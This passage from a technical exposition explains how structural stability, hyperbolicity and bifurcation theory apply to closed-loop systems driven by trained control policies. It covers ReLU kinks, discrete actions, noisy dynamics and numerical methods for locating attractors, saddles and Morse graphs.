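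Equivalence near each piece of Ω does not guarantee equivalence over the whole state space. Near each saddle in the plane, the closed loop with w = 0 is equivalent to the one with small nonzero w, but no global φ exists because it would have to map the trajectory joining the saddles onto another trajectory joining saddles, and there is none at nonzero w. Transversality removes this obstacle. Robbin's construction extends the shrinking and growing directions from each piece of Ω to a neighbourhood, combines the extensions, and solves for φ over the whole state space. *Transfer Operators and SRB Measures for Axiom A Diffeomorphisms* (2026) explains that transversality makes the extensions from different pieces compatible where they overlap, and that it persists under small changes.

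This construction also helps with a problem from the previous section, where a robot that stops at the charger and one that stops at the stairs counted as topologically equivalent. *On sensitivity to initial conditions and uniqueness of conjugacies* (2016) notes that the conjugacies Robbin and Robinson built vary continuously with the system. For a small enough change, φ moves each state only slightly, so every attractor stays close to where it was and cannot jump from the charger to the stairs. If F has continuous second derivatives, *Holder stability of diffeomorphisms* (2007) shows that φ can also be Hölder continuous, meaning that states a distance d apart end up at most a constant times d^α apart, for some fixed α > 0. The map in the earlier example that raised distances to the power 0.32 is of this kind.

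### From functions to weights

For a policy, what matters is a small change in the weights. If both F and its derivative with respect to the state,

DF = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s),

depend continuously on the state and the weights together, then on a compact region a small enough change in the weights changes both by as little as we like. Suppose the closed loop at w₀ is structurally stable, so that every system within some distance ε of it is equivalent to it. There is then a δ > 0 such that all weights within δ of w₀ give closed loops within ε. This is an open ball of weights with qualitatively the same behaviour.

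A policy with tanh units satisfies the continuity condition if the environment's response is smooth. Large internal weights can still make the policy's slope sensitive to small weight changes. A single unit contributes β·tanh(ωx) to the action, and its slope at 0 is βω. If ω = 50, changing β by 0.01 changes the action by less than 0.01 but changes the slope at 0 by 0.5. A ReLU policy fails the condition because its slope jumps at the kinks, so it needs separate treatment.

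A closed loop can keep its pattern under every small weight change without being structurally stable, as the policy a = −wx³ showed earlier. This is partly because the weights affect the system only through the action. In the sliding-mass task from the first section, each step adds the velocity to the position no matter what the policy is, so the mass can rest only at zero velocity.

Widening the policy network helps less than one might expect. *Structural Stability and Hyperbolicity Violation in High-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, by Albers and Sprott, relies on theorems by Hornik and colleagues showing that networks with one hidden layer can approximate smooth maps and their derivatives as closely as desired. A large enough policy can therefore closely approximate almost any altered version of itself, but the weights required may be far from the current ones.

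Some weight changes leave the function unchanged. For example, in the policy a = −x³ + β·tanh(ωx) with β = 0, changing ω does not affect the closed loop. Someone who perturbed only ω would conclude that the policy is perfectly robust, but with ω = 1, changing β to 0.0001 splits its attractor in two. Swapping two hidden units also preserves the function, so weights well outside the ball can give the same closed loop.

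The theorem does not give a value for δ. In the running example, the attractor near −1 meets the repeller and disappears at c = 2/(3√3), or about 0.3849002. The closed loop is structurally stable at c = 0.3849, just as it is at c = 0, but 0.3849 is only about 0.0000002 below the value at which the attractor disappears. Storing c as a 16-bit floating-point number rounds it to about 0.38501, which removes the attractor. Structural stability alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a policy's behaviour will survive rounding or further fine-tuning.

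### A checklist of assumptions

The theorems assume a good deal about the closed loop, and trained policies often violate one or more of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Usual failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The state space is bounded | Positions or velocities can grow without limit | Restrict the analysis to a trapping region |
| No trouble at the boundary | An attractor sits at a wall or joint limit | Enlarge the region, or model the contact |
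| Each step has a smooth inverse | Resets, long time steps, one-step controllers | Use a smaller region or the results for non-invertible maps |
| First derivatives are continuous | ReLU units, clipped actions, collisions | Use methods for non-smooth systems |
| The rule is fixed and deterministic | Random actions, time-varying inputs | Use methods for random systems, or add a clock to the state |
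| All of Ω is hyperbolic | Missed saddles, lines of resting states | Search for unstable states, remove neutral coordinates |

Smale kept the state space compact because unbounded spaces allow different behaviours at infinity. For example, under the policy a = −x + wx³ with w = 0, every start state on the line converges to 0. At w = 0.0001, repellers appear at −100 and +100, and any trajectory starting beyond them diverges to infinity. On the whole line, w = 0 is therefore in the bifurcation set. But if the robot never leaves the interval from −10 to 10, its qualitative behaviour there doesn't change until w reaches 0.01.

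A trapping region only helps if trajectories cross its boundary strictly inwards. For example, the system dx/dt = −x on the interval from 0 to 1 has its attractor at the edge, 0. Changing the policy so that dx/dt = −x − 0.001 moves the resting state to −0.001, just outside the interval. Extending the interval to −0.5 avoids this, because the velocities at both ends then point inwards and are large enough that a small change cannot reverse them. When trajectories run along the boundary instead, a flow can be structurally stable without satisfying Axiom A, as in the examples by Labarca and Pacifico that Mañé cites.

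Hyperbolicity has to hold on all of Ω, including saddles and repellers that ordinary simulation almost never reaches. A count related to the Morse inequalities in Smale's survey helps detect any that were missed. In continuous time, if the trapping region is a ball and every resting state inside is hyperbolic, the resting states with an even number of growing directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The running example fits, with two attractors and one repeller. Anyone who finds three attractors and only one saddle in such a region has missed at least one resting state.

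Neutral directions can also come from the task. A policy that only has to stop a vehicle has a resting state at every position, so none of these resting states is hyperbolic. Dropping position from the state removes this neutral direction if position affects neither the policy nor the vehicle's response.

### When a step cannot run backwards

Smooth motion in continuous time can be reversed, so sampling it at regular intervals gives an invertible map. When a policy acts in discrete steps, the closed-loop map may not be invertible. For example, resetting the environment to a fixed start state discards the state in which the episode ended.

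Long time steps can have a similar effect. Simulating the running example at c = 0 with time step 0.1 replaces x by x + 0.1(x − x³). This map has turning points at about ±1.91, and states on either side of one can have the same next state. Between −1.5 and 1.5 the slope is positive, and the map sends that interval strictly inside itself, so restricting the analysis to it restores invertibility.

Restricting the region doesn't help when the turning point is at the attractor. If the policy is scaled to a = k(x − x³) with the same time step, the eigenvalue at the attractors is 1 − 0.2k, which is 0 at k = 5. Local convergence is then as fast as possible, and the attractors easily pass the hyperbolicity test. However, each attractor is a turning point of the map only at k = 5. Any φ would have to map turning points to turning points and resting states to resting states, so the closed loop at k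 = 5 is not equivalent to those at nearby k. The weight k = 5 is therefore in the bifurcation set, even though both attractors survive.

More generally, Iglesias, Portela and Rovella (2017), in *C¹ stability of endomorphisms on two dimensional manifolds*, show that a structurally stable map cannot have critical points, which are states where its derivative matrix has no inverse. On a line, a change that is small in value and slope can flatten the map over a short interval around a turning point, so that every state there has the same next state. Requiring second derivatives to also stay close rules out this change, and some maps with critical points are then stable.

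Axiom A does not guarantee structural stability, even for a map without critical points. For example, the map on pairs of angles that sends (x, y) to (3x + y, x + y) has eigenvalues of about 3.41 and 0.59, so the whole state space is hyperbolic. But two different states map to each state, so every state has many possible pasts, and its unstable manifold can depend on the past. For this map, all pasts give the same unstable curve through a state, but a small change to the map can give different pasts different curves. No continuous change of coordinates can turn one curve into several, so the map is not structurally stable.

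Feliks Przytycki, and separately Mañé and Pugh, showed that everywhere-hyperbolic maps are structurally stable only if they are invertible or expand in every direction. Pugh and Peixoto's overview omits this restriction, so its claim that everywhere-hyperbolic non-invertible maps are structurally stable is too broad.

Iglesias and colleagues give stronger conditions that every structurally stable map must meet. On each indecomposable piece of Ω, the map must either expand in every direction or be one-to-one, and unstable manifolds must cross both one another and the stable manifolds transversally. In two dimensions, any map that meets these conditions and has no critical points is structurally stable. In higher dimensions this is a conjecture, which Berger lists as proved only in special cases.

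One way to avoid the problem is to compare complete histories instead of single states. A history is a sequence of states, infinite in both directions, in which each state leads to the next. Berger and Kocsard prove in *Structural stability of the inverse limit of endomorphisms* (2013) that, under Axiom A and a suitable transversality condition, the pattern of histories survives small changes, even when there are critical points.

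This suits controllers that reach their target in one step. If the next state is x + a, the policy a = −x sends every state to 0, while a = −0.99x shrinks each state to a hundredth of its size. The two maps are not equivalent, because only the first merges different states, but on the interval from −1 to 1 each has exactly one complete history, which stays at 0 forever. However, the comparison leaves out states with no possible past, which may include the start states. If the start states matter, a trapping region that contains them is more useful.

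Critical points don't necessarily rule out stability if only the recurrent set matters. *On the inverse limit stability of endomorphisms* (2010) cites an example by Mañé and Pugh of an Ω-stable map where one of the attracting pieces contains critical points, and still contains them after small changes to the map.

### Many state variables

In low dimensions, structural stability is typical. Structurally stable systems are dense on orientable surfaces, by Peixoto's theorem, and also among invertible maps of a circle. Smale showed in 1966 that this fails in higher dimensions, where some systems have only structurally unstable systems near them.

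A simplified picture shows how instability can persist. If horizontal lines fill a region of the plane, the lowest point of the parabola y = x² + w always touches the line at height w. Changing w changes which line the parabola touches but never removes the contact. In a closed loop, the lines can be stable manifolds of a chaotic set, and the parabola can be part of an unstable manifold. Strong transversality then fails for every system in the neighbourhood, so by Mañé's theorem none of them is structurally stable. The closed loops can also keep changing type as w varies, because contact with the stable manifold of a cycle differs from contact with a stable manifold that belongs to no cycle. By contrast, the saddle connection in the plane disappeared as soon as w moved away from 0.

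Recurrent policies easily have enough state variables for this to matter. The sliding-mass controller from the first section has 102, counting its 100 hidden units, the position and the velocity. Morse-Smale systems are structurally stable in any dimension, so a policy that always settles into one of a few hyperbolic resting states can still meet the conditions. But its stability needs checking, and if the check fails, slightly adjusting the weights may not make the policy stable. Ralph Abraham and Smale showed in 1970 that systems meeting the weaker requirement of Ω-stability aren't dense either. Newhouse later found that systems near some tangencies can have infinitely many attractors.

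How much this matters in practice depends on what must be preserved. Albers and Sprott varied the parameters of neural networks that predict the next value of a sequence from earlier ones, and measured how fast nearby trajectories separated. They concluded that in high-dimensional chaotic regimes, structural stability may hold only on parameter sets too small to observe. Small parameter changes altered the topology very often, but the general type of motion persisted. These numerical experiments used networks without an environment, so they do not establish that trained policies behave the same way, but they suggest that a high-dimensional policy could fail the classical test at most weight settings even if small weight changes have very little effect on its overall behaviour.

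## Policies with kinks, discrete actions or random choices

Many trained policies contain ReLU units, choose from a short list of actions or draw their actions at random, so the theorems above do not cover them. Part of the classical result still holds in each case, but behaviour changes at different places in weight space.

### Kinks

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Changing the weights moves this kink. For example, raising b from 0 to 0.001 in max(0, x − b) changes the output by at most 0.001, but for x between 0 and 0.001 the slope drops from 1 to 0. A smaller change in b narrows that interval, but the drop stays the same size. Structural stability compares policies by their slopes as well as their outputs, so the two policies don't get close however small the weight change, and the theorem gives no ball of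 safe weights.

A hyperbolic resting state that lies away from every kink still persists. If the weight changes are small enough, the kinks stay out of some neighbourhood of the state, and the closed loop is smooth there, so the earlier argument applies. Trapping regions also persist, because they depend only on the values of the closed-loop dynamics, not on their derivatives.

Trouble starts when a weight change moves a resting state onto a kink, which is called a border collision. Glendinning and Simpson (2024), in *Extended normal forms for one-dimensional border-collision bifurcations*, study it through the map

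next x = ν + s_L x for x ≤ 0, and ν + s_R x for x ≥ 0,

where ν moves the resting state and the two slopes describe the closed loop on either side of the kink.

Suppose the next state is x + a and the policy is a = ν − 0.5|x|, which two ReLU units and a bias ν can produce. The closed-loop map has slope 1.5 for negative x and 0.5 for positive x, with a kink at x = 0. For positive ν there is an attractor at 2ν and a repeller at −2ν. They meet at the kink when ν = 0. For negative ν there is no fixed point, and the state decreases without bound.

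A smooth closed loop can lose an attractor in much the same way. The map x + ν − x² has an attractor at √ν and a repeller at −√ν, which also meet at ν = 0. Glendinning and Simpson point out that the smooth and kinked maps are topologically conjugate near 0 whenever their values of ν have the same sign. However, the attractor's eigenvalue in the smooth map is 1 − 2√ν, which rises towards 1 as the collision approaches, while in the kinked map it stays at 0.5 until the attractor disappears. An eigenvalue well inside the unit circle is therefore weak evidence of safety for a ReLU policy unless the resting state is also well away from the nearest kink.

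If both slopes lie between −1 and 1, the collision is harmless and the attractor just crosses the kink. Glendinning and Simpson call this a trivial border-collision bifurcation. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) use "border-collision bifurcation" only for collisions that change the behaviour, some of which they link to sudden jumps in training loss. We follow this narrower usage.

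Other collisions have no counterpart in smooth one-dimensional systems. With the policy a = ν − 0.5x − 4·max(0, x), the closed-loop map has slope 0.5 for x < 0 and −3.5 for x > 0. The state settles at −0.2 when ν = −0.1, but cycles through about 0.093, −0.227 and −0.013 when ν = 0.1. This cycle is attracting because the product of the slopes along it, −0.875, has magnitude below 1. It appears as soon as ν becomes positive, and its size is proportional to ν. For some other slopes, the state never settles into a cycle. *The two-dimensional border-collision normal form with a zero determinant* (2024) shows which pairs of slopes give a stable cycle, chaos or no attractor.

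With more state variables, we compare the derivative matrices A and B on the two sides of the kink. In the generic case, one resting state crosses the kink if det(I − A) and det(I − B) have the same sign, and two resting states meet and vanish if the signs differ. An attracting resting state may not stay attracting as it crosses, even if all eigenvalues of A and B lie inside the unit circle, because alternating between the two matrices can make deviations grow. It does stay attracting if A and B both shrink deviations in the same norm. In *Border Collision Bifurcations in Two Dimensional Piecewise Smooth Maps*, Banerjee and Grebogi count eleven qualitatively different types of collision with the kink for just two state variables.

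The environment can also introduce kinks. When a robot finger presses on a table, the contact force is zero in the air and grows with the depth of the press, like the output of a ReLU. Let x be that depth, negative in the air, and suppose dx/dt = w − x − 30·max(0, x), where w is the policy's target depth. In continuous time the finger always comes to rest. With time steps of 0.1, the map from one step to the next has slope 0.9 in the air and −2.1 in contact. The finger still comes to rest if the target is just above the surface (w < 0), but if the target is just below it (w > 0), the finger chatters irregularly between −0.11w and 0.1w. If the contact is rigid, the velocity jumps at impact, so the closed loop has a discontinuity where this model has a kink.

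### Discrete actions

A policy that picks the action with the highest score switches abruptly where two scores tie. If the state is continuous, the next state jumps as the current state crosses the switching surface. For example, suppose a heater raises the temperature x by 0.1 per step when x is below w, and otherwise lets it fall by 0.1. From any starting temperature, x ends up alternating between two values 0.1 apart, but which two depends on where it started. No cycle attracts nearby temperatures, so the hyperbolicity test fails.

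A trapping region still works here. Every temperature within 0.15 of w moves to within 0.1 of w, and this interval remains a trapping region if w shifts by 0.02. In general, a trapping region near a switching surface has to contain the result of every action the policy might choose after a small weight change.

If there are only finitely many states, as in a grid world, there is a clean replacement for the classical theorem. Let Q(s, a; w) be the score of action a in state s, and assume that it varies continuously with w. The tie set contains every w for which two actions share the highest score in some state. The argument then runs as follows:

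1. At a weight vector w₀ outside the tie set, the best action in each state leads by a positive gap. There are finitely many states, so the smallest gap g is positive too.
2. By continuity, there is a ball around w₀ in which every score moves by less than g/2. The best action in each state therefore stays the same.
3. The successor map, which sends each state to the next one, is then constant throughout the ball.
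4. The weights outside the tie set form open cells, meaning connected regions. A map that is constant near every point of a connected region is constant on the whole region, so each cell has a single successor map.

A continuous training path can therefore change the successor map only if it meets the tie set. The bifurcation set is a subset of the tie set and can be smaller.

In one example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with walls at both ends. In cell s, the score for moving right exceeds the score for moving left by s − w, so the robot moves right from cells numbered above w and left from those below. The scores tie in one cell when w is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. When w is between 2 and 3, the robot ends at cell 1 if it starts in cell 1 or 2, and at cell 5 otherwise. Once w rises past 3, a robot that starts in cell 3 ends at cell 1 instead of cell 5.

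Two finite systems are topologically equivalent exactly when relabelling the states turns one successor map into the other. Reversing the order of the labels along the corridor turns the map just below w = 3 into the map just above it, so w = 3 is not in the bifurcation set, even though the behavioural goal of a robot starting in the middle changes completely there. At the other four ties, the basin sizes or the number of attractors change, so those four weights make up the bifurcation set.

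This argument fails when the state is continuous. For almost any weights, the scores tie on the switching surface, so the smallest gap between them is zero.

### Tasks that need a jump

Training only continuous policies is not always an acceptable way to avoid discontinuities, because for some tasks no continuous policy is safe. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for tasks in which the start states surround an obstacle and every trajectory must reach a goal region by a fixed time without hitting the obstacle.

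The proof follows a ring of start states around the obstacle. If the policy and the environment are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their slopes are bounded, the state at each later time depends continuously on the start state. The ring therefore moves as an unbroken loop. If the policy is safe, the loop never touches the obstacle, and by the deadline all of it is inside the goal region. Any loop in that region can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle. Moving the ring to the goal region and then shrinking it would therefore reduce the original ring to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible. Adding memory does not help if the hidden state always starts at the same value, because the position still depends continuously on the start state.

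Zou and colleagues also trained policies to steer a simulated vehicle round an obstacle in the middle of a road. Near the centre line, the continuous policies averaged "steer left" and "steer right" and drove straight ahead. In their own method, the network outputs several actions with a probability for each, and the policy takes the most probable one, so the action can jump. In a closed-loop test, this policy avoided the obstacle from lateral positions of +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres. A mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second hit the obstacle from a central start under the continuous policy, but the jumping policy avoided it from every start tried.

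The impossibility theorem does not explain the failures on the simulated road, because positions across one end of a road do not surround the obstacle. A continuous policy can be safe there by always passing on the same side. A second theorem in the paper covers this case and shows only that a continuous policy can't match the best solution if that solution uses both sides.

The paper's title uses "bifurcation" to mean a jump in the action as the state varies at fixed weights, which differs from the sense used here. A policy that needs such a jump falls outside the classical theorems at every safe weight setting. Small weight changes also move the line where the policy jumps, so vehicles that start close to that line can pass on the other side, even if the overall pattern stays the same.

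### Random choices

If the policy samples its actions, or if the sensors or the environment are noisy, the current state determines only the probabilities of the next one. The closed loop is then a Markov kernel P(s, A; w), which gives the probability of moving from state s into a set of states A. A distribution μ over states is stationary if one step leaves it unchanged:

μ(A) = ∫ P(s, A; w) μ(ds).

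On a bounded state space, suppose the noise can carry the state from anywhere to anywhere in a single step, with a smooth and strictly positive probability density. The stationary distribution is then unique, as Diks and Wagener (2006), in *A weak bifurcation theory for discrete time stochastic dynamical systems*, note. It also varies continuously with the weights if the kernel does. To see why, measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in probability that they give to any set. Under this kind of noise, the next-state distributions from all starts share some common part of total probability α > 0, so each step multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most 1 − α. If a weight change moves every next-state distribution by at most δ, the distance d between the old and new stationary distributions satisfies

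d ≤ (1 − α)d + δ, so d ≤ δ/α.

If the state space is unbounded, the dynamics must also pull distant states back, as the −x³ term does in the running example. Otherwise, the probability can spread out forever, and a stationary distribution may not exist.

With noise of this kind there is only one long-run outcome, so strictly speaking the separate attractors are gone. They survive as long-lived states. Adding noise of strength ε to the running example gives

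dx = (c + x − x³)dt + √(2ε) dW,

where dW is a standard random kick. The drift is the downhill slope of the potential V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − cx, so the attractors sit at the bottoms of two wells and the saddle sits at the top of the barrier between them. *Kramers' law*, the subject of *Kramers' law* (2011), gives the mean time to cross from one well to the other when the noise is weak:

mean time ≈ 2π / √(V″(well) · |V″(saddle)|) · exp(barrier height / ε).

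At c = 0 the wells have depth −1/4 and the saddle has height 0, so the barrier is 1/4. The curvatures are 2 and −1, so the formula gives a mean escape time of 4.44·exp(0.25/ε), which is roughly 660 time units at ε = 0.05 and 98,000 at ε = 0.025. Whether −1 still counts as an attractor therefore depends on how long the policy runs. At the lower noise level, an escape is very unlikely in an episode of 100 time units, but a policy that runs for a million time units will probably switch wells about ten times.

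A change of weights can greatly shorten these times without causing a bifurcation in the noise-free loop. At c = 0.2, well below the value at which the noise-free attractor disappears, the left-hand barrier falls to about 0.082, and the mean escape time at ε = 0.025 drops from 98,000 to about 150. The long-run shares of the two wells are also sensitive to c. The stationary density is proportional to exp(−V/ε), so at ε = 0.025 the right-hand well holds half the probability at c = 0 and about 98% at c = 0.05. This change is continuous, as the theorem requires, but it might look abrupt if the policy were sampled only at those two weights.

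Kramers' formula fails when a curvature is zero. In *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, Berglund and Gentz (2008) derive a replacement for the pitchfork, in which one resting state splits into three. Kramers' formula also assumes that the drift is the negative gradient of a potential, which is rarely true of a closed loop with several state variables. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the formula to systems without this property, and *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) covers motion with inertia.

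### Noise that cannot reach everywhere

If the noise has a fixed maximum size, attractors can survive in the strict sense. Suppose the running example at c = 0 receives an arbitrary push u(t) whose size never exceeds a bound below 0.3849. The restoring velocity x − x³ reaches a size of 0.3849 between the saddle and each attractor, so no such push can move the state from one attractor to the other. A bound above 0.3849 allows crossings, so the set of states reachable from each attractor changes at that value.

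Noise in the policy also doesn't guarantee a unique stationary distribution when episodes end at a goal. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the episode ends at cell 1 or cell 5, and the robot moves right from cell s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(s − w)/0.5)). The robot stays at whichever end it reaches, so there is more than one stationary distribution, but the chance of finishing at each end is still continuous in w. For a start in cell 3, the chance of finishing at cell 5 falls from about 56% at w = 2.9 to 44% at w = 3.1. Under the greedy policy, it drops from 100% to 0% at w = 3.

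### Stability of the long-run distribution

In 1988 Christopher Zeeman proposed a version of structural stability that compares stationary densities instead of trajectories. Evans (1989), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Dynamical Systems*, gives the construction. Start with a closed loop ds/dt = f(s) and add noise of strength ε. The stationary density u solves

εΔu = div(u f),

where Δu measures how noise spreads probability and div(u f) measures how the motion carries it. For f(x) = −x, the solution is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε. Two densities u and u′ have the same shape if there are smooth, invertible changes α of the state and β of the height with β(u(s)) = u′(α(s)). A closed loop is Zeeman stable if, for arbitrarily small ε, every closed loop close enough to it has a density of the same shape.

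On a compact state space, Zeeman-stable systems are typical in any number of dimensions, which is not true of structurally stable systems. However, the density shows where the state spends its time and little about how it moves. In Evans's example, a state that goes round a circle forever, slowing down on one side, can have a density with the same shape as that of a circle with one attractor and one repeller. Evans therefore judges Zeeman's criterion unsuitable for studying long-term behaviour.

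A system can also be structurally stable without being Zeeman stable. The running example is such a system at c = 0, where the two peaks of its density are equally high. Any other small c makes one peak higher, and no function β can turn equal heights into unequal ones. The more probable well also switches from left to right as c increases through 0. As ε tends to 0, all the probability collects at the left-hand attractor if c is negative and at the right-hand one if c is positive, so the long-run behavioural goal in this limit jumps at c = 0.

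Zeeman's criterion remains sensitive to small changes even when noise is added. The policy a = −x³ gives a density with one peak, and a = 0.0001x − x³ gives one with two. At ε = 0.05, the dip between the two peaks is about 0.000005% of their height, which no experiment would detect, but the two densities still count as different under the criterion.

*Stochastic Stability for Flows with Smooth Invariant Measures* (2011) traces the question of what happens as the noise vanishes to work from 1933, including a paper by Andronov, Pontryagin and Vitt that appeared four years before Andronov and Pontryagin's note on rough systems. A long-run distribution of the noise-free system is stochastically stable if the unique stationary distributions under small noise converge to it as the noise tends to 0. This definition keeps the weights fixed, so stochastic stability does not determine the effect of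 changing them.

### Two kinds of stochastic bifurcation

Ludwig Arnold distinguished two ways a noisy system can change qualitatively. In a phenomenological bifurcation, or P-bifurcation, the stationary density changes shape. In a dynamical bifurcation, or D-bifurcation, trajectories that receive the same noise start or stop converging.

Without noise, the policy a = wx − x³ has an attractor at 0 that splits into two when w becomes positive. With noise, the state's probability density changes from one peak to two at w = 0, which is a P-bifurcation, but two copies of the system that receive identical noise eventually merge for every w, even if they start on opposite sides of 0. Hans Crauel and Franco Flandoli concluded in 1998 that additive noise destroys the bifurcation. *The dichotomy spectrum for random dynamical systems and pitchfork bifurcations* (2013) disputes this and proposes an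 additional indicator, based on the range of possible growth rates of the gap between nearby copies. The average rate can hide a change, because for positive w the gap grows for as long as both copies stay close to 0, even though it shrinks on average.

Diks and Wagener describe practical drawbacks of both kinds of bifurcation. The number of peaks in a density depends on the coordinates. For example, an exponential density is highest at 0 and has no peak at positive values, but the same data on a logarithmic scale have a peak. Detecting a D-bifurcation requires two runs with identical noise, which field data almost never provide. This second problem is minor for a policy in a simulator, where one can reuse the random seed.

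Diks and Wagener's own proposal compares the joint density of two successive states with the density they would have if they were independent:

f(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) p(x₂)).

A change of coordinates relabels the points at which this ratio is evaluated but doesn't alter its values. Two systems count as equivalent if a change of coordinates matches the critical points (peaks, dips and saddles) of their ratios. On a compact state space, the systems that keep their type under every small change are open and dense, so a small change can turn almost any system into one of them. In an example on a circle, lowering one parameter from −0.85 to −0.95 changes the number of critical points, but the stationary density shows no qualitative change. A stable histogram of the states a noisy policy visits therefore doesn't establish that its dynamics have kept their type.

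## Finding the attractors and testing them for hyperbolicity

To apply the tests so far, we need to know the closed loop's resting states and cycles. In the running example dx/dt = c + x − x³, we can find them just by solving a cubic. With a neural network in the loop, we have to search for them numerically, and every step of the search can miss some.

### Finding candidates

The search starts with a bounded region of states that the closed loop never leaves. In continuous time, it is enough to check that the velocity points inwards all along the boundary. A finite set of samples can establish this if there is a bound on how fast the velocity changes between them. Suppose the inward component of the velocity is at least 0.5 at every sample and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. If every boundary point lies within 0.04 of a sample, the inward component is at least 0.1 everywhere on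 the boundary.

In discrete time, the check has to cover the whole region, not just its boundary, because a single step can carry a state from the interior out of the region. With time step 1, the running example at c = 0 becomes the map 2x − x³. This map sends both ends of the interval from −1.05 to 1.05 to points inside it, at about ±0.94, but it sends 0.82 to about 1.09, which is outside.

The next step is to simulate the closed loop from many random starts, discard the early part of each rollout and group the states where the rollouts end up. For a recurrent policy, the starts must vary the hidden state as well as the environment. Rollouts easily miss attractors with small basins. If a basin fills 1% of the region, at least one of 300 random starts lands in it with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A basin that fills 0.1% needs about 3,000 starts for the same probability.

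A rollout can also appear to settle where there is no attractor. At c = 0.4, the running example has a single attractor, near 1.16, but the velocity around −0.58 is only 0.015. A rollout from −1.5 is still near −0.55 after 10 time units and seems to have come to rest, but it takes roughly another 10 time units to leave that region.

### Refining resting states

Newton's method turns a rough end state into an accurate resting state. If F is the map that advances the closed loop by one step, each iteration replaces s by

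s + (I − DF)⁻¹ (F(s) − s).

In continuous time, each iteration subtracts J⁻¹v from s, where v is the velocity at s and J is the derivative matrix of the velocity at s. For the running example at c = 0.2, starting from x = 1, the iterates are 1.1, 1.0882 and 1.0880, the last of which is correct to four decimals.

Newton's method does not depend on which way the state moves, so it finds unstable resting states as easily as attractors. At c = 0, a rollout from 0.1 ends at +1, but one Newton step from 0.1 lands at −0.002, next to the repeller. From a poor starting point, the method can jump far away or never converge. It also fails where I − DF has no inverse, as when an attractor and a saddle merge.

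A slower but steadier alternative is to minimise the squared speed, ‖F(s) − s‖², by gradient descent. The descent can stop at a local minimum of the speed that is not a resting state, such as −0.577 when c = 0.4. A candidate should count as a resting state only if its speed is zero to within rounding error.

### Refining cycles and computing multipliers

We refine a cycle in continuous time by placing a section across it, a surface that the trajectory crosses once per lap, and applying Newton's method to the first-return map. Suppose a robot patrols a circle of radius 1 at angular speed 1, and its distance r from the centre follows dr/dt = 0.1r(1 − r²). A lap takes 2π time units, and a small deviation from r = 1 shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.4π), or about 0.28, per lap. This factor is a Floquet multiplier, which plays the same role for a cycle as an eigenvalue does for a resting state in discrete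 time. Deviations along the cycle neither grow nor shrink, but the first-return map excludes them.

A simulator's time steps rarely land exactly on the Poincaré section, so one has to interpolate the crossing. This method misses any cycle that never crosses the section, and rollouts provide candidates only for attracting cycles. For ReLU networks, the SCYFI algorithm can also search for unstable cycles. If the rollouts neither settle nor repeat, the closed loop may be chaotic, in which case Lyapunov exponents are more useful than Floquet multipliers.

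In discrete time, the multipliers of a cycle through the states s₁, …, sₙ are the eigenvalues of the product DF(sₙ)⋯DF(s₁). Checking the eigenvalues at each state separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose a cycle alternates between two states. The derivative matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) at one state, and rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) at the other. Every eigenvalue of both matrices is 0.5, which suggests that the cycle is stable. But their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so deviations grow more than fourfold every two steps.

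The test is least reliable for eigenvalues with magnitude close to 1, the border between shrinking and growing. If the computed eigenvalue is 0.9999, a small error in the position of the resting state could mean that the true value is above 1.

### Finding saddles and basin boundaries

Rollouts move away from saddles, so finding them requires a different method, bisection. It begins with two starting states that lead to different attractors. Each step simulates from the midpoint between them and keeps the half whose ends still lead to different attractors. In the running example at c = 0.2, 20 halvings of the interval from −1 to +1 locate the repeller, which lies on the border between the two basins of attraction, to within two millionths, at about −0.209.

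With more state variables, the border is a curve or a surface, and the point that bisection finds on it is usually not the saddle. But a trajectory that starts very close to the border follows it for a while, and often slows down near a saddle before leaving to one side. The point where it moves most slowly is a good starting point for Newton's method. If the trajectory leaves the border too early, one can bisect again from the point it has reached.

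Rollouts started on either side of a saddle along each growing direction show where trajectories leaving it go. If one of these rollouts passes very close to another saddle, there may be a saddle connection.

Bisection misses saddles that do not lie on a border between basins, such as one whose outgoing routes all end at the same attractor. It also rarely reaches states with several growing directions. Newton's method from many random starts finds some of these, and the count of resting states described earlier can show that one is missing, but the count still comes out right if the search missed a cycle, or missed both an attractor and a saddle.

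### Morse graphs

However many rollouts one runs, a random search cannot prove that it has found everything. A Morse graph can rule out recurrent states in parts of the region, because its construction accounts for every state there. The construction has four steps, shown here for the running example at c = 0:

1. Divide the region into cells. We cut the interval from −2 to 2 into eight cells of width 0.5.
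2. From each cell, draw an arrow to every cell that its states can reach after a fixed time τ. With τ = 1, the cell from 0 to 0.5 maps onto the interval from 0 to about 0.84, so it gets arrows to itself and to both neighbours, counting the one it only touches at 0.
3. Find the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of cells where arrows lead from every cell to every other. Here they cover −1.5 to −0.5, −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1.5. The two outermost cells lie on no closed path, so they contain nothing recurrent.
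4. Make each component with at least one arrow inside it a node, and connect the nodes by the routes between them. The middle node leads to both of the others, which lead nowhere else, so these two contain the attractors. If every path from a cell leads to only one of the attractor nodes, the cell belongs to that attractor's basin.

In this example, the graph assigns every state from 0.5 to 2 to the right-hand attractor and every state from −2 to −0.5 to the left-hand one. The states in between are undecided because their cells have paths to both.

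For most closed loops nobody can compute the exact image of a cell, so the second step needs a bound. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) simulates only from the corners of each cell, then draws an arrow from that cell to every cell within L·d/2 of where a corner lands. Here d is the diameter of a cell and L is a bound on how much the map stretches distances.

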